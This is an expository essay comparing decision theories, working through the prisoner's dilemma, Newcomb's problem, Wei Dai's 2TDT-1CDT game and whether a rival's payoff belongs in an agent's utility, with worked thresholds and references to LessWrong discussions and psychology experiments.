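# Whether a Rival's Payoff Matters to an Agent's Utility, and What This Means for Comparing Decision Theories

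## What do payoff, utility and winning mean when two agents play the same game?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Game theory covers cases where the outcome also depends on what other agents choose. Both fields contain competing rules for choosing. A natural way to compare two rules is to imagine agents that follow them and see how each fares, but "faring well" has more than one meaning when the agents play against each other.

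Two agents who will never meet again play a single match, each choosing in private to cooperate or defect. One cooperates and gets 0 points, and the other defects and gets 6. Two people are watching, Ruth and Owen. Ruth thinks the score is enough to prove that the cooperator's policy has failed. Owen is not convinced. He wants to know what the cooperator was after, what it would have got by acting differently, and how the same policy does against an opponent that reasons as it does, and he can't learn any of this from the defector's 6 points.

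Part of the disagreement is about what these words mean. A payoff is what a player gets from a game, such as money, points, years of freedom or offspring. Utility is a number that represents everything the agent cares about in an outcome, which may or may not include what other players get. A player gains utility from her opponent's payoff if she is fond of him, or from his losses if she hates him. Many writers use one number for both payoff and utility. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses dollars to stand for utility throughout, which does no harm as long as each player cares only about her own dollars.

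An agent's absolute payoff is what it receives, regardless of what others receive. Its relative payoff is what it receives minus what its rival receives, or, with many players, its rank or share among them. In the match above, the cooperator has an absolute payoff of 0 and a relative payoff of −6.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The match is one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker named the game, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*. In Tucker's story, a prosecutor invites each of two prisoners to confess. Each can defect by confessing, which betrays the other, or cooperate by staying silent.

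Four letters stand for the payoffs. A player who defects on a cooperator collects the temptation, T. Two cooperators each get the reward, R. Two defectors each get the punishment, P. A player who cooperates with a defector gets the sucker's payoff, S. Any game of this form with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. With T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, the possibilities are these:

| Own move | Opponent's move | Own payoff | Opponent's payoff | Relative payoff |
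|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Cooperate | 6 (T) | 0 | +6 |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 5 (R) | 5 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 (P) | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 (S) | 6 | −6 |

If the opponent cooperates, defecting pays 6 and cooperating pays 5. If the opponent defects, defecting pays 1 and cooperating pays 0. Defecting pays one point more whatever the opponent does, which means it strictly dominates cooperating. The opponent faces the same table and can reason the same way. Both defect and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 5 that mutual cooperation pays. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing its move alone.

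The argument assumes only that each player knows its own payoffs, prefers higher payoffs to lower ones, and has payoffs that capture what it cares about. The players don't have to be selfish. Two people raising money for different charities could face the same table, with the points going to their causes. The last assumption fails for a player who cares only about relative payoff. That player would find the two middle rows equally good and would have no reason to regret a 1–1 result.

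### Causal, evidential and logical decision theories

The dominance argument for defecting becomes contentious when the opponent is a copy of the agent. Decision theorists usually approach that case through Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in box B only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. The contents can no longer change.

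Under the main decision theories, an agent should multiply the utility of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, add up the results to get the act's expected utility, and choose the act with the highest expected utility. The theories differ in which probabilities they use.

An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. Its choice cannot change what is in box B, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only box B, whatever box B contains. The same reasoning applies to a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. If the copy cooperates with probability c, which the agent cannot influence, cooperating has an expected payoff of 5c and defecting has an expected payoff of 6c + (1 − c) = 5c + 1. Defecting yields one point more for every value of c, so two CDT agents defect on each other and get 1 point each.

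Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected outcome, counting the act itself as evidence. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so it is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is strong evidence that box B is empty, so it is worth only $11,000. Against a copy, let q be the probability that the two moves match. Cooperating is worth 5q and defecting is worth q + 6(1 − q), so an EDT agent cooperates once q exceeds 0.6. This threshold depends on the payoffs, and Isaac King, in *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2023), puts it at 75% for a version with prison terms of 0, 1, 2 and 3 years.

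The logical decision theories are a family of newer proposals. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives their common rule as "Choose as if controlling the logical output of your decision algorithm." A good predictor has, in effect, a working model of the agent's procedure. If the procedure outputs "take one box", the model very probably did too, and the million is there. So the agent takes one box, and by similar reasoning it cooperates with its copy.

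EDT agents do the same in both cases, but for different reasons, and Yudkowsky and Soares use another problem to separate them. In it, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives most of them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard reading, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, though some defenders of EDT dispute this. A CDT agent smokes, and so does an agent following a logical decision theory, because a lesion, unlike a predictor, contains no model of anyone's reasoning.

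Three members of the family recur in the literature. In August 2009 the cryptographer Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* on the discussion site LessWrong. Dai proposed that an algorithm should choose its output by considering what follows in every program that runs it or something logically equivalent to it. This became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), because the algorithm does not first update its probabilities on what it observes. Later that month Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had already been working on his own theory, outlined timeless decision theory (TDT) in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. TDT adds a node for the result of the agent's own computation to an ordinary causal diagram, and the agent chooses as if setting that node. Dai replied with a test case whose payoffs were 6, 5, 1 and 0. Yudkowsky gave the full account in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010).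 In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent asks which output of its decision procedure would bring about the best outcome, whereas a CDT agent asks which physical act would. Yudkowsky and Soares name David Gauthier and Gary Drescher among those who explored similar ideas earlier.

### Why a copy's choice might follow from one's own

The argument for cooperating with a copy is that the agent and the copy run the same procedure on the same problem, so they will reach the same answer, just as two working calculators both show 7,336 when somebody enters 6,288 + 1,048. While deliberating, the agent does not know what the answer will be, so it considers both possibilities. If the answer is "cooperate", both cooperate and the agent gets 5. If the answer is "defect", both defect and it gets 1. The agent cannot get 6 or 0, because those outcomes would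 require the same procedure to give two different answers to the same problem. Since 5 is more than 1, the procedure concludes "cooperate" for both the agent and the copy.

No signal passes between the rooms. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made this point with long division in a June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985). In his example, other people have sealed their answers to 507 divided by 13 in envelopes. You are about to seal your own answer, 49, when you find a slip and correct it to 39. The correction changes what you expect the other answers to be, but it doesn't change the answers themselves.

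A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still defect. The copy is in another room, so the agent's choice can't affect its move, and defecting earns the agent one more point whichever move the copy makes. Cooperating would be "auspicious but not efficacious," in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, because it would be a good sign about the copy but would not make the copy cooperate.

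A CDT agent and an agent following a logical decision theory differ in what they hold fixed when they imagine choosing differently. The CDT agent holds fixed everything its act does not cause, including the copy's move. The other agent lets the copy's move vary with its own. Both approaches have a difficulty. The CDT agent compares its options partly by outcomes, 6 and 0, that it has every reason to think will not occur. The other agent has to reason about a logical impossibility, because its procedure has only one correct output and it must ask what would follow from a different one. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and they call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

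Exact copies are rare, so it matters how far the argument extends beyond them. Hofstadter extended it to all rational players. He argued that if reason alone determines the answer, every rational player will reach the same one, so each need only ask which move would be better if all made it. He called players superrational if they reason this way and count on one another to do so, and Yudkowsky presented TDT as a formal version of the idea. King's essay defends much the same view as Hofstadter's, and Steven Byrnes objected to it in a comment. Byrnes accepted that cooperation is rational between perfect twins, but said that two agents can both be rational while running very different procedures. Cooperating with an opponent like that gives an agent no reason to expect cooperation back.

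### Two meanings of winning

Hofstadter had tried his idea on twenty friends. Each sent in one move to be played against all nineteen others, with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0 for T, R, P and S. His letter told them to get as much money for themselves as they could, not to aim to be the winner. He wrote that they should be happier with $30, even if nine defectors got more, than with $19 in a tie where everyone defected.

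Fourteen of them defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. If the aim was to beat the others, the defectors succeeded. By the standard in the letter they did rather poorly, since everyone would have got $57 if all had cooperated. The cooperators did even worse, getting less than the $19 they would each have got if all had defected. The game was hardly a test of superrationality, though. Hofstadter complained that his cooperators had made their choice for the wrong reasons. One had flipped a coin, and another did not want to appear in print as a defector.

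The slogan "Rational agents should WIN", which has shaped much of the later argument, has the same ambiguity. Yudkowsky coined it in January 2008, in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, to criticize people who admit that taking both boxes predictably leaves them poorer but still call it the reasonable choice. He added that an agent whose utility function has a term for other people should win their happiness too. On that reading, winning means getting as much as possible of whatever one wants, and a rival's payoff matters only to an agent that cares about it. But the essay also recommends looking at which agents leave with the most money and working back from there to what is reasonable, which involves comparing agents with each other.

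In Newcomb's problem, it is easy to miss the difference between doing better than other agents and doing better than one would have done by choosing differently. The players are not rivals, since one agent's million takes nothing from the others. Those who take one box usually end up richer than those who take both and, by their own account, richer than they would have been had they taken both. In a prisoner's dilemma the two comparisons can give different answers, as an exchange between Byrnes and King shows. Byrnes imagined copying the code of King's cooperative agent and adding one exception, an instruction to defect against the original. The edited agent would match King's everywhere else and take the biggest prize when they met, so Byrnes said it would be doing "strictly better" and asked whether rationality shouldn't be about "systematized winning". King answered that his agent could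 read the other's code, would see the exception and would defect as well, leaving the edited agent with less than it could have had by cooperating. Byrnes was comparing the edited agent's payoff with that of King's agent, while King was comparing it with what the edited agent could have had.

Jaime Sevilla distinguished more sharply between scoring well and outscoring a rival in a comment on Yudkowsky (2016), *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, where a lone defector outscores a crowd of agents who cooperate because they reason alike. Sevilla could not see how the cooperators had lost, since they score about twice what they would have if they had all defected. They would lose only in a different game, where the payoff is 1 for outscoring the defector and 0 for failing to.

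Some philosophers reject both measures. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz maintains that taking both boxes is rational even though almost everyone who takes only one gets a million dollars. He therefore rejects the old taunt "Why ain'cha rich?" as a test of rationality.

Ruth can point out that the opponent got 6 and the cooperator got 0, but she still has to explain why an agent that wants points for itself should care about its opponent's score. Even by the absolute measure, though, the cooperator gave up a point in this match, because it would have got 1 by defecting if its opponent's move had stayed the same. Owen therefore has to defend cooperating by its results in matches against agents that reason alike, where cooperating brings 5 and defecting brings 1. Whether those matches make up for the 0 depends on how often they occur, and on whether the cooperator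 could have defected in this match without also defecting in those.

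## How does a defector out-earn agents who cooperate because they reason alike?

Owen's case works only if some, but not all, possible opponents reason as the cooperator does, and the cooperator can't tell whether it has met one of them. Wei Dai's test case, posted under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* in August 2009, meets both conditions. Dai offered it as an example where TDT "clearly loses and CDT clearly wins".

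### Dai's game with three players

Omega, a stock character in this literature who can build and predict other agents, hosts the game. Omega has made two AIs that run TDT. One wants only paperclips and the other only staples, so neither cares how the other does. You design a third player. Omega gives your player's source code to the two AIs, which is fair because you already know how they work, and then picks two of the three players at random to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Neither selected player learns which opponent it faces. Omega's AIs cannot rewrite themselves, and the payoffs are the familiar 6, 5, 1 and 0.

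Suppose you submit a CDT agent, which will defect. A TDT player in the match has read your agent's code and knows this. It also knows that it is equally likely to be facing your agent or the other TDT player, which will make the same move it does. If it cooperates, it gets 5 against the other TDT player and 0 against your agent, an average of 2.5. If it defects, either opponent will defect too, and it gets 1. So it cooperates. Your agent can only meet a TDT player, so it gets 6 whenever it plays.

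If you submit a TDT agent instead, all three players cooperate and yours gets 5. Dai concluded that you should submit a CDT agent whichever theory you follow yourself.

The TDT players know that your agent will defect if they meet it, but they cooperate anyway because they expect an average of 2.5 from cooperating and only 1 from defecting. A CDT agent in the position of one of them would treat the other TDT player's cooperation as fixed, so it would expect defecting to bring 6 half the time and 1 half the time, an average of 3.5. A TDT player rejects that figure because the other TDT player's move would match its own.

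### The same game in a large population

On LessWrong, cousin_it (2010) answered a reader's question in *Another attempt to explain UDT* with a list of open problems. The first was "2TDT-1CDT", which is now the game's name. Vladimir Nesov replied by asking how it was not already resolved. Thirteen years later, Dai answered him with a version in which a random mutation turns one member of a group of TDT agents into a CDT agent. All the agents know that this has happened, but not which of them has changed. Dai called the mutant's advantage a "weird outcome" that did not necessarily show TDT to be wrong, and added that Yudkowsky had also come to think it might be a real issue.

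Dai put the problem in its most general form in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). A population consists mostly of TDT or UDT agents, with a few CDT agents that nobody can identify. Random pairs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and the CDT agents do better. Dai listed the question of what this implies among seven problems and considered most of them wide open.

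The general case needs only a little algebra. Let p be the share of correlated agents in the population, and suppose that everyone else always defects. The population is large enough that every player has the same chance, p, of meeting a correlated agent. If the correlated agents cooperate, each of them expects

pR + (1 − p)S.

If they defect, then everyone is defecting and everyone gets P. The correlated agents therefore do better by cooperating when pR + (1 − p)S > P, which rearranges to

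p > (P − S) / (R − S).

Yudkowsky lists mutual cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma among the results of TDT, but with payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0, a TDT agent cooperates with a stranger only if the probability p that the stranger is an agent like itself is above 1/5. If p is 0.1, cooperating would earn it 0.5 on average and defecting would earn it 1, so it defects. Cooperating only some of the time wouldn't help. If each correlated agent cooperates with probability x, it expects 1 + x(5p − 1), which is highest at x = 1 when p is above 1/5 and at x = 0 when p is below 1/5.

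While the correlated agents cooperate, a defector expects pT + (1 − p)P. Subtracting what a cooperator expects gives the defector's lead:

p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S).

Since T > R and P > S, the lead is positive however large the share of correlated agents. In the running example, T − R and P − S are both 1, so the lead is 1 for every p above the threshold.

| Share of correlated agents (p) | Their better policy | Correlated agents earn | Defectors earn | Everyone earns if all defect |
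|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | Cooperate | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Cooperate | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | Cooperate | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1 |

At p = 0.9, a cooperator gets 5 in nine matches out of ten and 0 in the tenth, for an average of 4.5. A defector gets 6 in nine and 1 in the tenth, for an average of 5.5. If the correlated agents switched to defecting, both groups would average 1. The defectors would lose 4.5 points and the cooperators 3.5, so the defectors benefit more from the cooperators' policy than the cooperators do.

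The lead is constant because of the particular payoffs used here. With Hofstadter's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1/3 and the lead grows with p. At p = 0.9, a cooperator would average 2.7 and a defector 4.6.

The lead is also larger in a small group, because a lone defector never plays another defector. With m cooperators and one defector, the defector always gets 6, while each cooperator averages 5(m − 1)/m, so the defector's lead is 1 + 5/m. This is 3.5 in Dai's original game, where m is 2, and about 1.05 with 99 cooperators.

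### Three comparisons

The within-game comparison, which is the one Ruth makes, compares different agents in one population. At p = 0.9, the defectors win by 5.5 to 4.5. Sevilla's answer for a similar tournament, applied here, would be that the cooperators lost only in relative payoff, since they got 4.5 when they could have had 1.

That answer is incomplete. The defector also earns more than a cooperator would have earned in its place, which is a difference in absolute payoff. In Dai's original game, for example, your entrant gets 6 if it is a CDT agent and 5 if it is a TDT agent. But in that game you choose which agent to submit, and your choice can depend on how you expect the TDT players to treat a CDT entrant. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if they decided to defect against any CDT entrant, to give you a reason to submit a TDT agent. If you expected that, you would submit a TDT agent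 and everyone would get 5. The TDT players would lose by this policy only if you ignored it, because they would then get 1 each instead of averaging 2.5.

Another commenter in the same discussion replied with a story that involves no designer. In each of two universes, a child is born into a large population of TDT agents. Alice, in the first universe, is a TDT agent. Bob, in the second, has a random mutation that makes him use CDT. Both play many prisoner's dilemmas with neighbours who cannot tell what kind of agent they are facing. With the payoffs from the running example, Alice gets 5 in each match and Bob gets 6. The commenter suggested that Bob's life will be much happier than Alice's. Threats from the neighbours could not have prevented this, because nobody chose the mutation.

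Alice and Bob are a same-seat comparison, meaning that they occupy the same position and their neighbours behave in the same way. Bob has more points than Alice, and they never meet, so nobody has to care about rank to see the difference between them. The same holds if some of the neighbours are defectors. In a large population with p = 0.9, one more agent would average 4.5 as a cooperator and 5.5 as a defector.

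Cooperation earns more only in the whole-policy comparison, which is between all the correlated agents cooperating and all of them defecting. At p = 0.9, they earn 4.5 if they all cooperate and 1 if they all defect.

| Comparison | What it compares | Large population, p = 0.9 | Dai's three-player game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-game | A cooperator and a defector in the same population | 4.5 and 5.5 | 2.5 and 6 |
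| Same-seat | A cooperator and a defector in one position, with the others' moves fixed | 4.5 and 5.5 | 5 and 6, for your entrant |
| Whole-policy | All correlated agents cooperating and all of them defecting | 4.5 and 1 | 2.5 and 1, for Omega's two AIs |

In the large population, the first two rows have the same numbers because everyone faces the same mix of opponents. The rows differ in the three-player game, where your CDT agent finishes 3.5 points ahead of the TDT players but scores only 1 point more than a TDT agent would have if you had sent one instead.

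A defender of TDT can say that Alice never had the option of getting Bob's 6. If her procedure had led her to defect, her neighbours would have defected too, and she would have got 1. This seems right about what Alice could get by deliberating, if her neighbours really do run her procedure. But the mutation changed only one agent, so a different sort of agent in Alice's position would have earned more. Owen can therefore say that the correlated agents chose the better of the two policies open to them, but not that each of them gave up only rank by doing so.

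### What the players have to know

Several readers found the set-up suspicious. One commenter on Dai's 2023 post thought it strange that a player could tell what a UDT agent would do without being able to tell whether its opponent was a UDT agent. The commenter then saw that both could be true if all the players start with the same known code and a mutation occasionally turns one of them into a CDT agent. Everyone can then work out what the standard code will do and how common the mutants are, without being able to recognize a mutant.

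The correlated agents need to hold the same belief about p. An agent that believed p was 0.1 when the others believed it was 0.9 would run the procedure on a different input and defect. But the defector out-earns them only if it is hard to recognize. If everyone could see who was who, the correlated agents would cooperate with each other and defect on everyone else. At p = 0.9, they would then average 4.6, while the defectors would get 1 in every match.

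Some commenters took this as a reason not to worry. One called the problem a special case of a familiar advantage, which is having others think their choices are tied to yours when you know they are not. It resembles being able to cheat when everyone else believes cheating is impossible. The analogy is helpful but a little too strong, because the cooperators in Dai's population have no false beliefs. They know that one opponent in ten will defect, and cooperating is still their better policy.

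The commenter who had questioned the set-up also suspected that cooperation would collapse if the UDT agents could quietly change their own code. Someone disagreed, replying that a UDT agent considering becoming a CDT agent would expect the other UDT agents to make the same decision, and so expect to get 1 instead of 4.5. This reasoning doesn't apply to Bob, because he never decided to be different.

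One commenter also asked how a CDT agent could be sure that it was one, and suggested that it might have to avoid thoughts that would convince it that it was really a UDT agent. Another replied that being a CDT agent is a fact about how an agent chooses, which the agent need not consult while choosing. This is a good answer for the bare example, since the dominance argument has no premise about the agent's own type. The doubt is more serious for people, who are often unsure which theory they follow and can talk themselves into a different one. An agent like that may not be able to count on staying in Bob's position.

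### Whether the advantage belongs to CDT

A defector who out-earns a cooperating majority doesn't have to follow CDT. In the discussion under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Dai described three TDT agents, A, B and C, who differ only in their beliefs about one another. A and B believe that their choices are certain to match, and all three believe that C's choice is unconnected with the others'. Omega again picks two of them to play without knowing their opponent. C defects because of its belief, which puts A and B in the same position as the TDT players facing a CDT entrant. They average 2.5, and C gets 6.

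Someone asked in reply why A and B could not make their cooperation conditional on C's, and why C would not expect them to try. Dai answered that A and B see no point in it because they don't think C would respond, so the belief that the choices are unconnected is self-fulfilling. Neither side had a general theory of how such links arise. The example shows that running TDT is not enough to make an agent one of the cooperators, because it must also believe that its choice is linked to theirs.

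Yudkowsky had raised a related possibility in 2009. If an agent in a large correlated group defects, its opponent is much more likely to defect too. For an agent in a small group, the opponent is only slightly more likely to defect, so the agent loses less by defecting. Suppose a minority group makes up a share s of the population, its members all choose alike, and the majority cooperates whatever they do. The minority's members get 5 each if they cooperate. If they defect, they get 6 against the majority and 1 against each other, an average of 6 − 5s, which is more than 5 when s is less than 1/5. But Yudkowsky added that if every small group reasons this way, the small groups together form one large correlated group, which has much more to lose by defecting. An agent also can't easily join a small group on purpose, because others like it will be trying to do the same.

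A commenter on Dai's 2023 post imagined a population of UDT agents, with 99% in blue rooms and 1% in red rooms. The agents in red rooms could reason that they belong to a tiny, recognizable minority and defect, much as a CDT agent would. They would average 5.95, against 4.95 for the agents in blue rooms. But the commenter noticed that an updateless agent does not simply act on the colour it sees. If it chose a policy before learning its colour, it would expect 5 from cooperating in both rooms and 4.96 from defecting only in red rooms, so it would cooperate in both. The agents in red rooms would defect only if they already counted themselves as a separate group when they chose.

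A commenter who was developing a newer approach, infra-Bayesian haggling, described agents that first hold out for their best possible payoff, then gradually lower their demands until some coalition can guarantee its members what they ask. In Dai's three-player game, identical agents of this kind would all cooperate. If one lowered its demands much more slowly than the other two, those two might cooperate while the slow one defected. If all three moved at very different speeds, all might defect. The commenter had corrected some earlier claims while writing this and described the work as unfinished. Dai thought the account of the game plausible, provided that the mathematics worked out and there was a principled way to choose each agent's starting beliefs.

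These cases suggest that the defector earns more because the others cooperate without knowing that it is different, and following CDT is only one way to be different. But one reply under Dai's post pointed out that if two of the three players follow CDT and one follows TDT, the TDT agent gains no advantage from being in the minority, because all three defect and each gets 1.

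## Does a rival's payoff belong in an agent's utility?

In the large population with p = 0.9, the cooperators average a point less than the defectors, and Ruth counts that point against them. In standard decision theory, being a point behind is a loss only to an agent that minds being behind. Utility covers everything an agent cares about, so whether it includes a rival's payoff depends on the agent's preferences. Decision theory is about how to act on given preferences, and it has no rule that an agent should want the other player to do well or badly.

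### The true prisoner's dilemma

This answer is easy to forget, because the usual examples give payoffs in money or prison years and readers have feelings about the other player. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), Yudkowsky complained that textbooks ask readers to pretend they care nothing for the other prisoner, which he doubted people can do. Someone playing a stranger for dollars may prefer $3 each to $5 for herself and nothing for the stranger. She then has no wish to defect on a cooperator, so she isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the dollar amounts are.

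Yudkowsky's replacement pits humanity against a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and the substance that cures it can also be used to make paperclips. The two sides have to work together to produce the substance. Each then gets one chance to seize extra for itself, but seizing destroys some of the supply.

| Humans | Paperclip maximizer | Lives saved | Paperclips gained |
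|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Cooperate | 3 billion | 0 |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 billion | 2 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 billion | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 3 |

Humans don't care about the paperclips, and the maximizer has no feelings for them to consider. Yudkowsky chose the numbers to make readers indignant about giving up a billion lives for two paperclips. Both sides still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so the dilemma remains even without sympathy between the players. Any case for cooperating here has to come from a link between their choices.

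The example also raises a problem for Ruth, because a relative payoff makes sense only when both players receive the same kind of thing. Lives and paperclips have no common unit, so neither side is ahead if humanity saves nobody and the maximizer gains three paperclips. The same is true of Omega's two AIs in Dai's game, since one wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Switching to utilities doesn't help, because the zero point and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. Doubling all of one player's utilities doesn't change her choices, but it changes the difference between her utility and her opponent's.

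In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson replied that the entries in a payoff table are supposed to include everything a player cares about, including what happens to the other player. He said that most textbooks explain this correctly but most students still misunderstand it. Yudkowsky agreed about the theory but argued that the explanation won't sink in until students see an example where the numbers really are utilities.

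Another commenter worked out what happens when the players care about each other. Yudkowsky's abstract version of the game has utilities of 5, 3, 2 and 0 for T, R, P and S. Suppose each player's utility is a weighted average of the two payoffs, with twice as much weight on her own. If a lone defector receives 10 and the cooperator loses 5, their utilities are 5 and 0. So people who care about each other can still face a true prisoner's dilemma if the stakes are lopsided enough. They cannot face one if they weight both payoffs equally, because both players would then assign the same utility to any given outcome.

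John Rawls made a related assumption for a different purpose. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing what place they would have in it. He assumed that they are mutually disinterested: they take no interest in one another's interests, though their aims need not be selfish. He also assumed that they do not envy each other, so none of them would accept a loss just to leave others with less. Rawls compared them to players who try for the highest absolute score and don't care about the gap between their score and anyone else's. But he presented the absence of envy as a special assumption added to the ordinary idea of rationality, which suggests that the ordinary idea leaves room for envy.

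One worry about the standard answer is that it can be made to fit whatever an agent does. If an agent accepts a lower payoff, somebody can always say that it cared about the other player when it cooperated, or that it enjoyed winning when it defected. We can avoid this by settling what the agent wants before looking at what it does. Dai's game meets that condition, since Dai specified from the start what Omega's AIs want, and kindness can't be what makes them cooperate.

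### Giving the rival's payoff a weight

Suppose that an agent does care how its opponent does. The simplest way to write this is

utility = own payoff − k × opponent's payoff.

An agent with k = 0 cares only about its own payoff, and one with k = 1 cares only about its lead. A negative k means that it wants its opponent to do well. With payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0, the agent's utilities are as follows:

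| Own move | Opponent's move | Payoffs (own, opponent's) | k = −0.3 | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Cooperate | 6, 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 5, 5 | 6.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 1, 1 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0, 6 | 1.8 | 0 | −3 | −6 |

When an agent switches from cooperating to defecting, it gains 1 point and its opponent loses 5, whatever the opponent does. If the agent gains k units of utility for each point its opponent loses, defecting is better by 1 + 5k. This is negative when k is below −0.2, meaning that the agent values its opponent's points at more than a fifth of its own. Such an agent does better by cooperating in every case. Two such agents are not in a prisoner's dilemma and don't need an unusual decision theory to cooperate.

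A positive k makes defecting more attractive and reduces the gain from mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection by 4(1 − k), which is zero at k = 1. Two agents with k = 1 are playing a zero-sum game, where one player's utility is always the negative of the other's.

The same formula gives a new threshold for correlated agents. Suppose that they all have the same k, and that everyone else always defects. They do better by cooperating when

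p(5 − 5k) + (1 − p)(−6k) > 1 − k,

which rearranges to

p > (1 + 5k) / (5 + k).

At k = 0 this threshold is the familiar 0.2. At k = 0.5 it is about 0.64, so correlated agents would have to make up nearly two thirds of the population for cooperating to be the better policy. At k = 1 it is 1, and agents never gain by cooperating. If p is 0.9, cooperating is the better policy for any k below about 0.85, so an agent would have to care about its opponent's losses almost as much as its own gains for Ruth's complaint to be a reason to defect.

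Agents that cared only about their lead would all defect, score 1, and tie. They would do this whether they followed CDT or a logical decision theory, since defecting dominates and they have nothing to gain from cooperating together. If the lead were the goal, the prisoner's dilemma could not separate the two kinds of theory. The theories differ only for agents that want something besides a lead, and judging an agent with k = 0 by its lead tests it on a goal it doesn't have.

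This doesn't answer the case of Bob, the lone CDT agent among TDT neighbours, because his extra point is part of his own payoff. An agent with k = 0 may also want to hold a rival back to increase its own later payoffs, but those payoffs already include the benefit, so its utility needs no separate term for the rival's payoff.

### Which rival?

The formula compares an agent with its current opponent, but an agent could compare itself with other players instead. When the correlated agents cooperate at p = 0.9, each averages 4.5 points. This is 0.6 less than its opponents score against it, because it loses by 6 in one match out of ten. It is also 1 point below the defectors' average and 0.1 below the population average of 4.6.

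Suppose that the agents care about the population average, so that utility is own payoff minus k times that average. When the correlated agents cooperate, they get 5p each and the population averages 4p + 1. When they defect, both figures are 1. Cooperating is then the better policy when

p > 1 / (5 − 4k).

| k | Share needed if the rival is the opponent | Share needed if the rival is the population average |
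|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With k = 0.5 and p = 0.5, correlated agents should defect if they compare themselves with their opponents, and cooperate if they compare themselves with everybody. Their cooperation benefits most of the population, including themselves, so the average payoff is not far above their own. The choice of rival matters for every k between 0 and 1, but not at k = 0 or k = 1. Knowing only that an agent "cares about relative payoff" is therefore not enough to determine how it should play.

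Economists have to make similar choices when they model spending on status. *Cardinal Sins?*, a paper on conspicuous consumption, considers people who mind being behind more than they enjoy being ahead, people with rivalrous preferences, and people who compare themselves with the mean. In its model, if preferences are rivalrous, the best schedule of consumption leaves everyone better off than uncoordinated spending does, but if people are averse to inequality, it makes the rich worse off.

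### Do people pay to get ahead?

A prisoner's dilemma can't show whether a player cares about getting ahead, since defecting improves both their own score and their relative score. Psychologists needed games where a player has to give up points to get ahead. Minas, Scodel and colleagues (1960) used one called H4 in *Some descriptive aspects of two-person non-zero-sum games. II*. If both players cooperate, each gets 4. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 1. If both defect, each gets 0. Defecting always lowers a player's own score by 1 and the other's by 3, so it makes sense only for someone with k above 1/3.

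*Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* (2026), an essay that revisits the experiment, reports that at least one player defected in 72% of plays. A single defector is enough for a play to count, so individual defection was less common than that figure suggests. If partners chose independently, 72% of plays would correspond to about 47% of individual choices, which is still a lot for a move that always leaves the player a point worse off. Minas and his co-authors concluded that "maximization-of-difference" explained much of the play. According to the essay, confusion could explain part of it, because laboratories at the time did not routinely check whether subjects understood the payoffs.

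The essay also distinguishes between rivals. A player who wants to beat their opponent in H4 should defect, but one who wants to beat the population average should cooperate, because cooperators score more than defectors against any mix of opponents.

Charles McClintock and Steven McNeel studied a similar game, the maximizing difference game, in *Reward level and game playing behavior* (1966). In a standard version, two cooperators get 6 each, a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0, and two defectors get nothing. Defecting never earns a player more than cooperating would, and against a cooperator it earns less, but it can put the player ahead or stop the opponent from getting ahead.

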